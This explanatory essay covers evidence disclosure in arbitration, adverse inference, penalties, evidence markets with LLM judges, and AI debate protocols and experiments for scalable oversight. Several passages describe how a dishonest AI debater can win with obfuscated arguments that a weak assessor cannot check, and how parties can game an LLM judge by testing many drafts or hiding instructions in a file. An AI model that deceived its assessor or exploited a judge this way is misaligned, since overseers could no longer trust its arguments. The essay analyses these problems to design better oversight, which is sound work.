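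This rehearsal does harm when a party with a false claim can use it to raise its score as easily as a party with a true one. Under the random ranking it does no harm, because both economists are supposed to search for their best set, and the weaker one gains nothing by searching its 70 sets twice. Rehearsal that leads a party to include a missing invoice helps the assessor as well as the party.

Suppose incidental differences in wording move a model's score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. A party that writes 100 versions of the same case and submits the one that scores best gains about 2.5 points on average, without adding any evidence. If both sides do this, the gains roughly cancel out. But if only one side has a copy of the model, or the resources to do this, committing to the model in advance gives that side an advantage it would not have with an unpredictable human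 assessor.

### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

The case for publishing a decision rule is strongest when the rule requires evidence that a party with a false claim will struggle to produce. The two-women-or-two-men rule and the random ranking work only if the parties know about them. Publishing also lets honest parties learn which records to keep, so fewer records are missing for innocent reasons. An unpublished rule may not stay secret anyway, since Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out that applicants can learn it over time if similar decisions recur. That favours a law firm with hundreds of cases over someone with one. Their paper cites Canadian immigration and admission to the Indian Institutes of Technology as systems that already publish their criteria.

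The case for keeping the decision rule secret, as Bicakci's design for grant agencies does, is strongest when the assessor relies on signs that are easy to imitate, such as a confident tone or certain keywords. A truthful classifier does not need secrecy to prevent withholding, because even an applicant who knows exactly how it works has no reason to leave anything out. This holds only if applicants cannot invent features.

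An assessor can also announce a rule that is partly random. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when a single party wants a yes and chooses what to show, some non-random rule is always at least as good as any random one. Randomness can help, however, if the assessor chooses what to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives an example in which a claim is sound if at least two of three facts support it, and the assessor can check only one. If the party names two supporting facts and the assessor checks one of them at random, the assessor is wrong 19% of the time. The best non-random rule is wrong 25% of the time. With two parties, randomness can help even when the assessor checks nothing. Heckett and Conitzer give a game in which a rule that leaves some verdicts to chance has an error of 5%, while every non-random rule has an error of at least 5.6%.

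The operator of an LLM judge could publish many versions of the prompt and draw one at random after the deadline. Suppose the effects of a draft's wording on its score have a correlation of 0.3 between any two versions. A party that tested 100 drafts on one version and was then judged with another would keep only about 0.75 points of its 2.5-point gain. But a party with enough computing power would test each draft on all the versions and submit the one with the best average, which would still gain it about 1.4 points. Random drawing makes it harder to exploit the quirks of a single version, but parties can still exploit biases that the versions share.

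## Questioning, checking and penalties

An assessor gains a lot from seeing even one result that no party chose. Suppose, as before, that a seller submits three passes from ten tests, of which a good product passes eight and a bad one four. Those three passes left the assessor 50% confident that the product is good. The assessor now picks one of the other seven tests at random and asks for the result. A good product has five passes left among the seven and a bad one has one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of (5/7)/(1/7) = 5 and raises the assessor's confidence to 83%. A failure has a ratio of (2/7)/(6/7) = 1/3 and lowers it to 25%. If the assessor accepts the product after a pass and rejects it after a failure, it is wrong 21% of the time, instead of half the time. If it checks three of the seven tests and accepts the product when at least two are passes, it is wrong 7% of the time.

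The check is more informative than one random result would have been without any submission, when a pass would have had a ratio of only 0.8/0.4 = 2. This is because the seller of a bad product has already put three of its four passes on the form, so only one pass remains among the tests it left out.

The assessor has to make the draw itself, after the seller has submitted its results. If the seller could pick the fourth result, it would pick another pass whether the product was good or bad, since even a bad product has one pass left. The assessor also needs to know what there is to draw from, as it would with a numbered series of tests but not with a contractor's photographs.

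### Who should do the searching

When no numbered list exists, the assessor can search for evidence itself or leave the search to two opposed advocates. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied this choice for an organisation that cannot see how hard its investigators work and pays them according to the final decision.

An example shows why a neutral investigator is hard to motivate. She can search for evidence favouring the builder, the owner, or both. Each search costs her 1 and succeeds half the time. If she finds evidence for only one side, that side wins. Otherwise the verdict is an even split. If she does both searches, the builder and the owner each win a quarter of the time, and the other half are splits. But if she does only one search, chosen by a coin toss, the chances of each verdict are the same and her cost is halved. So no payment that depends only on the verdict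 can get her to do both.

Two advocates can be motivated with separate rewards. If each gets slightly more than 4 when their own side wins outright and nothing otherwise, both will search. An advocate who searches wins outright a quarter of the time, so the expected reward just covers the cost of searching, and one who does not search never wins.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to payments based on the outcome. If the organisation could pay for the evidence itself, the neutral investigator in the example would do both searches for a little over 2 per find. Even so, *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the analysis to such contracts, concludes that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Unseen effort is probably less of a problem for a software assessor,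 because its operator can log every search it runs.

Shin takes the parties' information as given and does not model the effort of gathering it. He finds that hearing both parties is strictly better than relying on the arbitrator's own investigation, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. In the earlier example of 200 disputes, A finds the decisive document 90% of the time and B finds it 50% of the time. A sceptical arbitrator who heard both made 10 mistakes. An arbitrator who searched alone, found the document 70% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin would make 30.

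In a 1996 version of the paper, Shin attributes the result to increasing returns. In the example, if A has a 70% chance of finding the document, raising B's chance from 50% to 70% prevents no mistakes, but raising it from 70% to 90% prevents 20. If an arbitrator investigated alone, each of these increases in the arbitrator's own chance would prevent 20. Hearing the parties therefore has no advantage here if both find the document 70% of the time.

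Other comparisons are less favourable to advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that an adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable evidence from each side, while a neutral investigator averages a sample, and finds that neither is always better. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that what the parties can afford limits how much they investigate. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2020) models parties who can distort their evidence at a cost. In the model, the two parties never both testify, and a party with strong evidence testifies but still exaggerates.

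*Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) considers a court that has all the evidence and chooses between two explanations of it, one from each side. If the court can always tell which explanation fits better, both sides end up proposing the best one, because a more self-serving one would lose to the other side's. If the court sometimes misjudges the fit, each side slants its explanation in its own favour. When slanting reduces one side's credibility less than the other's, decisions are biased towards the side with the more extreme and less likely explanation.

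In their formula, the plaintiff wins with probability

P^λ / (P^λ + D^λ),

where P and D measure how well each explanation fits the evidence and λ measures how well the court can tell. If the plaintiff's explanation fits two-thirds as well as the defendant's, it wins 40% of the time when λ is 1 and 12% when λ is 5. The bias disappears as the court becomes more discerning or the evidence accumulates. A neutral expert would be most useful where the assessor finds the rival explanations hard to compare.

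### Why cross-examination can make verdicts worse

An assessor can also learn about hidden evidence by having someone question the party who may be hiding it. In common-law trials, the opposing lawyer does this through cross-examination. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) find in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* that cross-examination without safeguards makes verdicts less accurate.

In one numerical example, a first document points to the correct side 70% of the time. In half of all cases there is also a second document, which is conclusive. A plaintiff who finds both can submit a favourable first document and hide an unfavourable second one. If the defendant has nothing to submit in response, the arbitrator rules for the plaintiff, because most plaintiffs in this position are right.

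Cross-examination is an imperfect test of whether the plaintiff is hiding something. The defendant's lawyer chooses the questions and wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible. But if too many honest plaintiffs failed, failure would no longer persuade the arbitrator, so the lawyer makes the questions harder only until a plaintiff who fails is as likely to be right as wrong. The prosecutor who incriminated innocent defendants with probability 3/7 used the same strategy.

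On Fluet and Lanzi's figures, out of 302 cases in which the plaintiff submits only the first document and the defendant is silent, the plaintiff is right in 175 and wrong in 127, including 52 in which the plaintiff is hiding the second document. Without questioning, all 302 plaintiffs win, so the arbitrator makes 127 mistakes. With cross-examination, 154 plaintiffs fail and lose, although 77 of them are right. The other 148 win, although 50 of them are wrong. The arbitrator still makes 127 mistakes, but 77 of them now hurt plaintiffs who should have won.

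Accuracy falls because both parties search less for evidence before the hearing. The defendant can try to discredit the plaintiff instead, and any evidence the plaintiff finds is now less likely to win the case.

The main safeguard is redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks follow-up questions. These can help a plaintiff whose answers looked bad only because the cross-examiner stopped at a convenient point. A cross-examiner who expects redirect has to choose questions whose results will hold up under it. If the resulting failure rates applied to the same 302 cases, the arbitrator would make about 103 mistakes instead of 127.

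The table gives Fluet and Lanzi's results for two sets of possible questions. In the second set, the answers more often suggest that the plaintiff is hiding something.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Hiding plaintiffs who fail | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| First set, cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
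| First set, with redirect | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Second set, cross-examination only | 76% | 13% | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
| Second set, with redirect | 83% | 38% | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

Redirect helps with both sets of questions, but with the second set the arbitrator would still do better to allow no questioning. The gain with the first set is small, at 0.6 percentage points.

In Fluet and Lanzi's model, an arbitrator who asks the questions reaches the same result as cross-examination followed by redirect, provided the arbitrator has the same questions available as the lawyers. One proposal in the dispute over American college hearings on sexual assault was for the accused to submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose among them. An AI assessor that writes its own questions would also be a neutral questioner, though some AI debate protocols leave cross-examination to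 the debaters. The model assumes that the arbitrator reasons perfectly, that parties answer truthfully and that nobody is punished for withholding evidence. A penalty for withholding could change how much evidence the parties look for and disclose.

### Dividing attention between two sides

Judges often give each side equal time or an equal number of pages. Cao and Sun (2026) show in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* that this can mislead an audience even when both sides have equally good evidence, and they suggest a different kind of equality.

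Suppose two research organisations each have 100 studies of a policy. One wants a high estimate and the other wants a low one. In both collections, 20 studies give a result of 9 and 80 give a result of 4, so the true average is 5. The audience averages the results it sees without asking what is missing. If each organisation fills the same number of pages, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and the audience concludes that the average is 6.5.

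Cao and Sun instead give every study its own slot in advance, and a slot stays empty if the owner withholds the study. The first organisation then publishes its twenty 9s and the second its eighty 4s. The average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5, which is correct. Both sides had an equal opportunity to publish, but the second published four times as many results because results that suit it are four times as common.

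This depends on the weight of a withheld study expiring. If an organisation can transfer the weight to its favourite results, the audience is back at 6.5. Cao and Sun prove that when both sides draw on the same kind of evidence and can transfer weight freely, no division of attention beats ignoring the evidence and guessing the average answer expected beforehand. (This result, like the others here, is for large collections of studies.)

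Equal shares of attention are no longer right if the two sides' evidence differs. Suppose the truth is 5, the first organisation's studies give 7 or 3 equally often, and the second's give 6 or 4. If the first shows only its 7s and the second only its 4s, an audience that sees them in equal numbers concludes 5.5. The first organisation should get only a third of the attention, because its favourable results are twice as far from the truth. The right share may also depend on the answer to the question, and then no share fixed in advance is right every time.

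The scheme is demanding because somebody must register every study beforehand and stop the owners from splitting one into several or adding new ones. It is also designed for an audience that makes no correction for selection, although people in experiments do make some. For an LLM judge, the practical lesson may be to set a fixed space for each item on an agreed list, which would stop both sides from transferring weight freely between items as they can under a limit of 20 pages for each side.

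### Missing documents and adverse inference

Suppose the assessor randomly picks test 6 to check, and the seller replies that the result is lost. When a court concludes that a missing document would have hurt the party responsible for it, lawyers call this an adverse inference. It is a sceptical inference with a stronger basis than one drawn from ordinary silence, because the court knows that the document once existed.

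The strength of the inference depends on how often documents disappear by accident. If every seller with a failing result says it is lost, and accidents also destroy one result in ten, the assessor hears "lost" from 36% of sellers with good products and 87% of those with bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.41, which is almost as damaging as a failing result. If accidents destroy half of all results, the ratio is 0.69, and the reply is much weaker evidence. The assessor may be able to order a seller to produce a result it is withholding, but may have to rely on inference if someone has destroyed it.

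Che and Severinov (2007), in *Lawyer Advising in Evidence Disclosure*, ask when the law should restrict such inferences. In their model, parties may or may not have evidence, and lawyers know better than their clients how the judge will interpret it. If lawyers disclose evidence whenever it helps their clients, restrictions are unnecessary and the lawyers' advice does not change the outcome.

The answer changes if lawyers can credibly commit to suppressing some favourable evidence, because silence then looks less suspicious. In the earlier example of a seller who has a report three-quarters of the time, hiding every report below 1/2, instead of below 1/3, would raise the average quality of silent sellers from 0.33 to 0.35. The worst sellers would gain, but those just below 1/2 would lose, so something must keep them from disclosing their reports. Che and Severinov find that a judge can limit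 the harm by committing in advance to place the whole burden of proof on one party.

### When a penalty deters

Without a separate penalty, an adverse inference does not stop a party from destroying harmful evidence. If the assessor notices the destruction, the party is at worst treated as if it had disclosed the evidence, and if the assessor does not notice, the party is better off.

Hiding or forging does not pay if

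gain < chance of detection × penalty,

where the penalty includes everything the party loses when caught, including the gain itself. Suppose a builder forges one of 20 invoices to gain $60,000, and the arbitrator contacts the suppliers behind two of them, chosen at random. The chance of detection is 10%, so the total penalty must exceed $600,000, which means a fine of more than $540,000 on top of losing the $60,000. If the arbitrator checks ten invoices, a fine of just over $60,000 is enough. The same condition applies to a party who hides instructions to an AI assessor in a file.

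Large fines cannot always replace checks. If the builder could afford a fine of only $40,000, the total penalty would be $100,000. The chance of detection would then have to be above 60% to deter forgery, so the arbitrator would need to check at least 13 invoices. The assessor gains more from deterring forgeries than from catching them. In the earlier forgery example, deterrence would raise the likelihood ratio from 1.6 back to 9, even for documents that nobody checks.

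Penalties can do harm when accusations are mistaken. If the check wrongly flags 5% of genuine invoices, an honest builder who has ten invoices checked by the arbitrator has a 40% chance of at least one being wrongly flagged. Honest parties might then leave out good evidence or not bring a claim. The assessor should hear the accused party's explanation before imposing a fine, for much the same reason that cross-examination should be followed by redirect.

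The assessor also has to keep checking even when the checks find nothing. If the penalty deters everyone, each check looks like a waste of money, but forgery becomes profitable again once the assessor stops checking. An announced schedule of random checks, which software could run automatically, would make it harder for the assessor to stop without anyone noticing.

### Paying for evidence and staking money on disputes

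In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding people for submitting evidence as well as penalising bad challenges. Their design extends prediction markets, in which people bet on the answer to a question, by letting traders submit evidence too. The market can use this evidence to settle questions that no future event will answer. For example, traders can submit test questions with answers to settle which of two language models is better at a task.

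The payment for evidence depends on how uncertain the market is. The same improvement in the evidence earns about half as much at market odds of 90 to 10 as at even odds. Traders can earn this payment without betting on either side.

A trader with a bet may still want to withhold evidence that hurts it. Hossain and colleagues limit the benefit by making the settlement partly random, so that no trader's evidence matters much, but this also makes the better model less likely to win. Suppose one model answers 80% of the questions correctly, the other answers 20%, and the largest trader holds a tenth of the evidence. By their formula, guaranteeing that withholding moves this trader's forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points would require so much randomness that the better model wins only 57% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that whoever set up the market can ignore the official winner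 and use the collected evidence directly.

An LLM judge decides whether to admit each piece of evidence, rejecting anything irrelevant, wrong or duplicated. When the market relies on the evidence to settle the question, traders have a limited time to challenge a ruling. They bid for the right to challenge by staking money, and the winning bidder submits a written counter-argument. If the judge then reverses the ruling, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses it. People who submit evidence do not have to stake anything, although Hossain and colleagues suggest requiring a stake as a possible addition.

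The paper argues that a trader who has no reason to think the judge was wrong has nothing to gain from a challenge. That seems too optimistic when the evidence also decides the bets. If a trader would make $5,000 from the reversal of a correct ruling and has a 10% chance of persuading the judge, a challenge with a $100 stake has an expected gain of $500 and an expected loss of $90.

The opposite problem arises when the judge is wrong and unlikely to reverse its ruling. With a stake of $100, a reward of $10 and no bet on the outcome, a challenge is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 91%. Since the appeal goes back to the same judge, a persistent bias would discourage challenges that could expose it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM judge "remains a centralized point of failure", but expect its errors to become rarer as models improve.

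## How AI debate protocols are meant to work

In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker assessor, usually a person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. For example, few people could check a proof thousands of pages long, but a second AI may be able to point to the line containing an error.

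In the basic version, two AIs each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the assessor decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the AIs to win by having them debate each other repeatedly, much as programs learned Go by playing against themselves. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting, not as a theorem.

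Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each answers the other's last point with the best objection available, so the debate follows one line through a huge tree of possible arguments instead of covering every advantage of each place. It ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the assessor's mind, which may be well after the assessor first feels sure.

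Unlike the parties to an arbitration, Alice and Bob choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The right answer is 18, but Alice says 19. The assessor can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all 64. So Alice must say how many of her 19 primes lie in each half of the range. At least one of those two counts must be wrong, and Bob picks one that is. Alice then splits the count for that half in the same way.

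| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

After six rounds of halving the range from 1 to 64, Alice has to defend the claim that 51 is prime. The assessor divides 51 by 3, gets 17, and decides for Bob. If Alice had given the correct count of 18 primes and split it honestly between the halves each time, she would have won whichever half Bob disputed. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the first trillion numbers would take 40 rounds.

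Irving and colleagues use prime counting to illustrate a general result about PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Moderate" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. One PSPACE problem is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, an assessor who can do only a moderate amount of work can get the right answer to any PSPACE question. If a single AI gave the same assessor an answer and a proof, the assessor could settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

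The result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, which is easy for 64 numbers but hopeless if the range runs up to a number with a thousand digits.

### How little of a debate the assessor has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits (single yes-or-no symbols) the assessor must read to reach the right verdict. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out an entire calculation as a list of elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. Bob then names a step that she got wrong. The assessor reads Bob's message, Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it. For a calculation with s steps, this takes

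log₂(s) + 3 bits.

That is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion, although Alice's list is a trillion entries long.

There is also a minimum number of bits the assessor must read. An assessor who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach at most 2ᵏ different positions in a file. If the right answer can depend on any bit of a million-bit file, the assessor must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading about 20 bits. Choosing bits at random reduces this number by at most a few. More complicated questions can require several times as many bits, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number grows only with the logarithm of the file's length.

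These figures again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They also count steps of pure logic, which are trivial to check. A contract dispute, by contrast, may come down to a single sentence that reasonable people read differently.

### Debate as a disclosure game

Bob points to the number 51 just as the owner produced the site survey when the arbitrator was about to award too much. Milgrom and Roberts's conditions therefore apply to debate too. Most importantly, the opponent must know of the mistake and be able to prove it to this assessor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly found that debate helped in practice when the critic was better than the assessor at telling right answers from wrong ones and the assessor checked what the critic said.

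An opponent can expose an omission only if it knows about it. Suppose Alice argues for a contractor and leaves out a damaging letter that only the contractor has. Bob can't produce the letter, however well he argues, and if he guesses that it exists, the assessor can't check his guess. The theorems about debate avoid this problem by assuming that both debaters have the same material, so they don't show that debate can fill gaps in that material.

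Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that debate needs some verifiable evidence, since two AIs cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. They describe a game in which two players can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the assessor cannot. Each player may say anything but can reveal only one pixel, which they cannot fake. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the assessor can take this as an admission that she is right. This sceptical inference is safe because Bob can see the pixel and would win by revealing it if Alice were wrong.

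Disclosure models assume an ideal assessor that is missing facts but works out everything that follows from the facts it has. In a debate, the assessor may have every fact and still be unable to work out what they imply. In the example of the number 51, the assessor could see the number but learned something from Bob that an ideal reasoner would have worked out alone.

Some results still apply to AI debate. The narrowing game works like Lipman and Seppi's arbitrator, who reached the right award by inviting objections, but it is much faster because it halves the range. A debate protocol is also a decision rule announced in advance, and it must place the burden of proof on someone.

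Silence is much harder to interpret. In a disclosure game, the assessor estimates how often a party in this position would have the document. In a debate, it would have to estimate how often Bob would find a flaw if there were one. Suppose Alice's argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and Bob raises no objection. If he finds 90% of flaws, the chance that the argument is flawed falls to 9%. If he finds 1% of them, it stays at almost 50%. Alice wrote the argument, so she has some control over how likely Bob is to find a flaw in it.

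### Doubly-efficient debate

Real debaters have limited computing power, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for protocols that are efficient in two ways. An honest debater should be able to win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The assessor should do far less work than either debater.

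In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a procedure: find the studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the rest statistically. People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the model treats human judgement as a black box that answers yes with some probability. The debate then goes as follows:

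1. **The claim.** Alice claims that the procedure, carried out in full with human judgements, would answer yes at least two-thirds of the time. Bob disputes this. (The protocol is for questions where the true figure is either above two-thirds or below one-third.)
2. **The estimates.** At each step, Alice estimates the probability of a yes, given the answers so far. For one study, she might say that there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw.
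3. **The draw.** The debaters pick the answer to that step at random, using Alice's probability. Each contributes a random number and they combine the two, so neither can control the result. They record the answer and go on to the next step.
4. **The challenge.** Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks that Alice's estimate is wrong.
5. **The check.** The assessor then puts that one question to human raters many times. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4, and Bob wins if it isn't. If Bob never challenges, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

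Bob gets only one challenge and loses if the estimate was good, so he has a reason to object only to real errors.

| | Work to do | How it grows with the length of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Carry out every step, predicting how people would answer | Slightly faster than in proportion |
| Bob | Do the same, and compare his estimates with hers | Slightly faster than in proportion |
| Assessor | Check one step at most | The number of human answers stays the same |

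An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Running the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to about 98%.

The fixed number of human answers can still be enormous. With the constants in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the check has a tolerance of at most 1/600 and requires about 20 million answers, even for the simplest procedures. They chose these constants to make the proof work, and a version they verified with proof-checking software uses different ones.

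The number of human answers needed also depends on how much small errors add up. The protocol requires that if the probability of every human answer shifts slightly, the probability of the final verdict shifts by at most K times as much, and the assessor's work grows with K². For example, a conclusion might require 100 separate judgements to all come out as yes. If each has a 99.9% chance of being yes, the conclusion holds 90% of the time, but if each has a 99% chance, it holds only 37% of the time. K must therefore be at least about 60. The protocol saves the assessor effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 10 here, so it would not help with this argument.

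Human judgement is also the standard of truth in this model, so if most raters share a mistaken idea of what counts as a methodological flaw, Alice wins by predicting their mistake.

The main limitation is that somebody must be able to write out the whole argument in steps people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own solution may be short while the version people can follow is far too long for the AI to produce. Alice would then have to go back to splitting a claim into parts and defending only one of them.

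### Flaws that nobody can find

Splitting a claim into parts brings back the problem of finding the false one. In tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate Update*) found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no solution. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how natural designs for splitting up a claim run into them.

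The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal the factors, and if the number is large enough, no publicly known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false. Bob knows this but can't tell which one, so he has a one-in-ten chance of picking it. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the range containing the factor every time is one in a million, and a number of the size used in cryptography would take hundreds of rounds.

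Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so questioning her would not help. In this example the assessor could run the quick test and ignore the debate, but an argument about engineering or law can have the same structure, and the assessor may have no such test for it.

The burden of proof now matters a great deal. If Bob loses whenever he fails to locate the flaw, Alice can win with false arguments. If he can win just by claiming there is a flaw somewhere, he can defeat honest arguments too.

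### Making the prover find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) places more of the burden on Alice. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on the part she picked until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

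Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and loses if she gets it wrong. In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's estimates also imply that her main claim is false, so he can answer her without finding the factor.

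Bob's probabilities for the parts of a claim must also be consistent with the one he gave for the whole, or Alice can profit from the difference. If he denies a true claim, he must eventually either contradict himself or have a human judge rule against him. The rewards increase each round so that an honest Alice gains more at that point than she lost earlier.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all ten statements are true and Bob says that exactly one is false. Alice knows they are all true, but each of his probabilities is off by only 0.1, so she gains very little by correcting one. With a thousand statements, each would be off by 0.001.

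The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies favour it, and two-thirds do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. For the ten statements about factors, ρ is 10 because one error is enough to make the conclusion wrong.

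If Alice's only argument for a true claim is unstable, she loses. Like the contractor whose records burned, she is right but cannot meet the burden of proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that future protocols could leave mathematical steps to proof-checking software and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

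The guarantee also covers only Bob's average result over many questions, and it assumes that he can adapt his strategy to Alice's. The bound on his computing work contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability that had caused an error in the original main theorem.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

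*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol that removes some of these limits. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.

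Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a question support her claim, when in fact fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she lists as supporting it must be false entries, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random, even if he doesn't know which are false. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single false entry could mean that she has no majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

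The table shows how quickly the work grows if each part splits again in the same way, through three levels.

| Alice's argument | Errors that could overturn it | ρ | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of papers agree | A quarter of the supporting papers | 4 | At least 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | One of the 50 | 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 |
| All 100 steps are correct | One of the 100 | 100 | At least 1 in 1,000,000 |

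An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. In the first row, about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching a lie. This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions can do fundamentally better on the same breakdown of a claim.

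Bob's random choice, like the assessor's random check of the tests a seller left out, works only if the list is complete. If Alice lists only 99 of 100 papers, drawing from her list cannot reveal the missing one, so the assessor has to establish separately that the list covers the literature.

If the assessor relies so heavily on random checks, an opponent may not always be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful. They show that an assessor can check a single AI efficiently if errors in a small share of the human judgements behind its conclusion would not change that conclusion. However, their method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice break down her claim as the debate goes on.

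All these guarantees concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) found that a debater can often choose among several sets of accurate claims that would all win, so a correct verdict does not determine what else the assessor comes to believe.

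## What AI debate experiments have found

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters play perfectly and that the assessor can check at least one step. Experiments with real models and people have given mixed results, which depended heavily on how much the assessor could see without the debaters' help.

### When the assessor cannot see the source

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked assessors questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Each question had two possible answers. Two AI debaters had the full story, and each argued for a different answer over three rounds. The debaters could quote the story, and software showed the assessor whether each quote matched the text.

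The comparison condition was consultancy, in which one AI argues to the assessor without an opponent. Khan and colleagues had the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and let the assessor ask it questions.

| Help given to the assessor | LLM judge's accuracy | Human assessors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

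The LLM judge scored little better than the 50% that an assessor would get by always believing the consultant. When the judge could read the story itself, it scored 92.5%.

The quotes were verifiable, so a debater could leave out a passage but could not pass off an invented one as verified. An opponent with the same story could supply whatever the other side left out. The human assessors' mistakes fit this account. In debates, they most often erred because the debater with the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotes. In consultancies, they most often erred because they failed to get the key quotes out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer.

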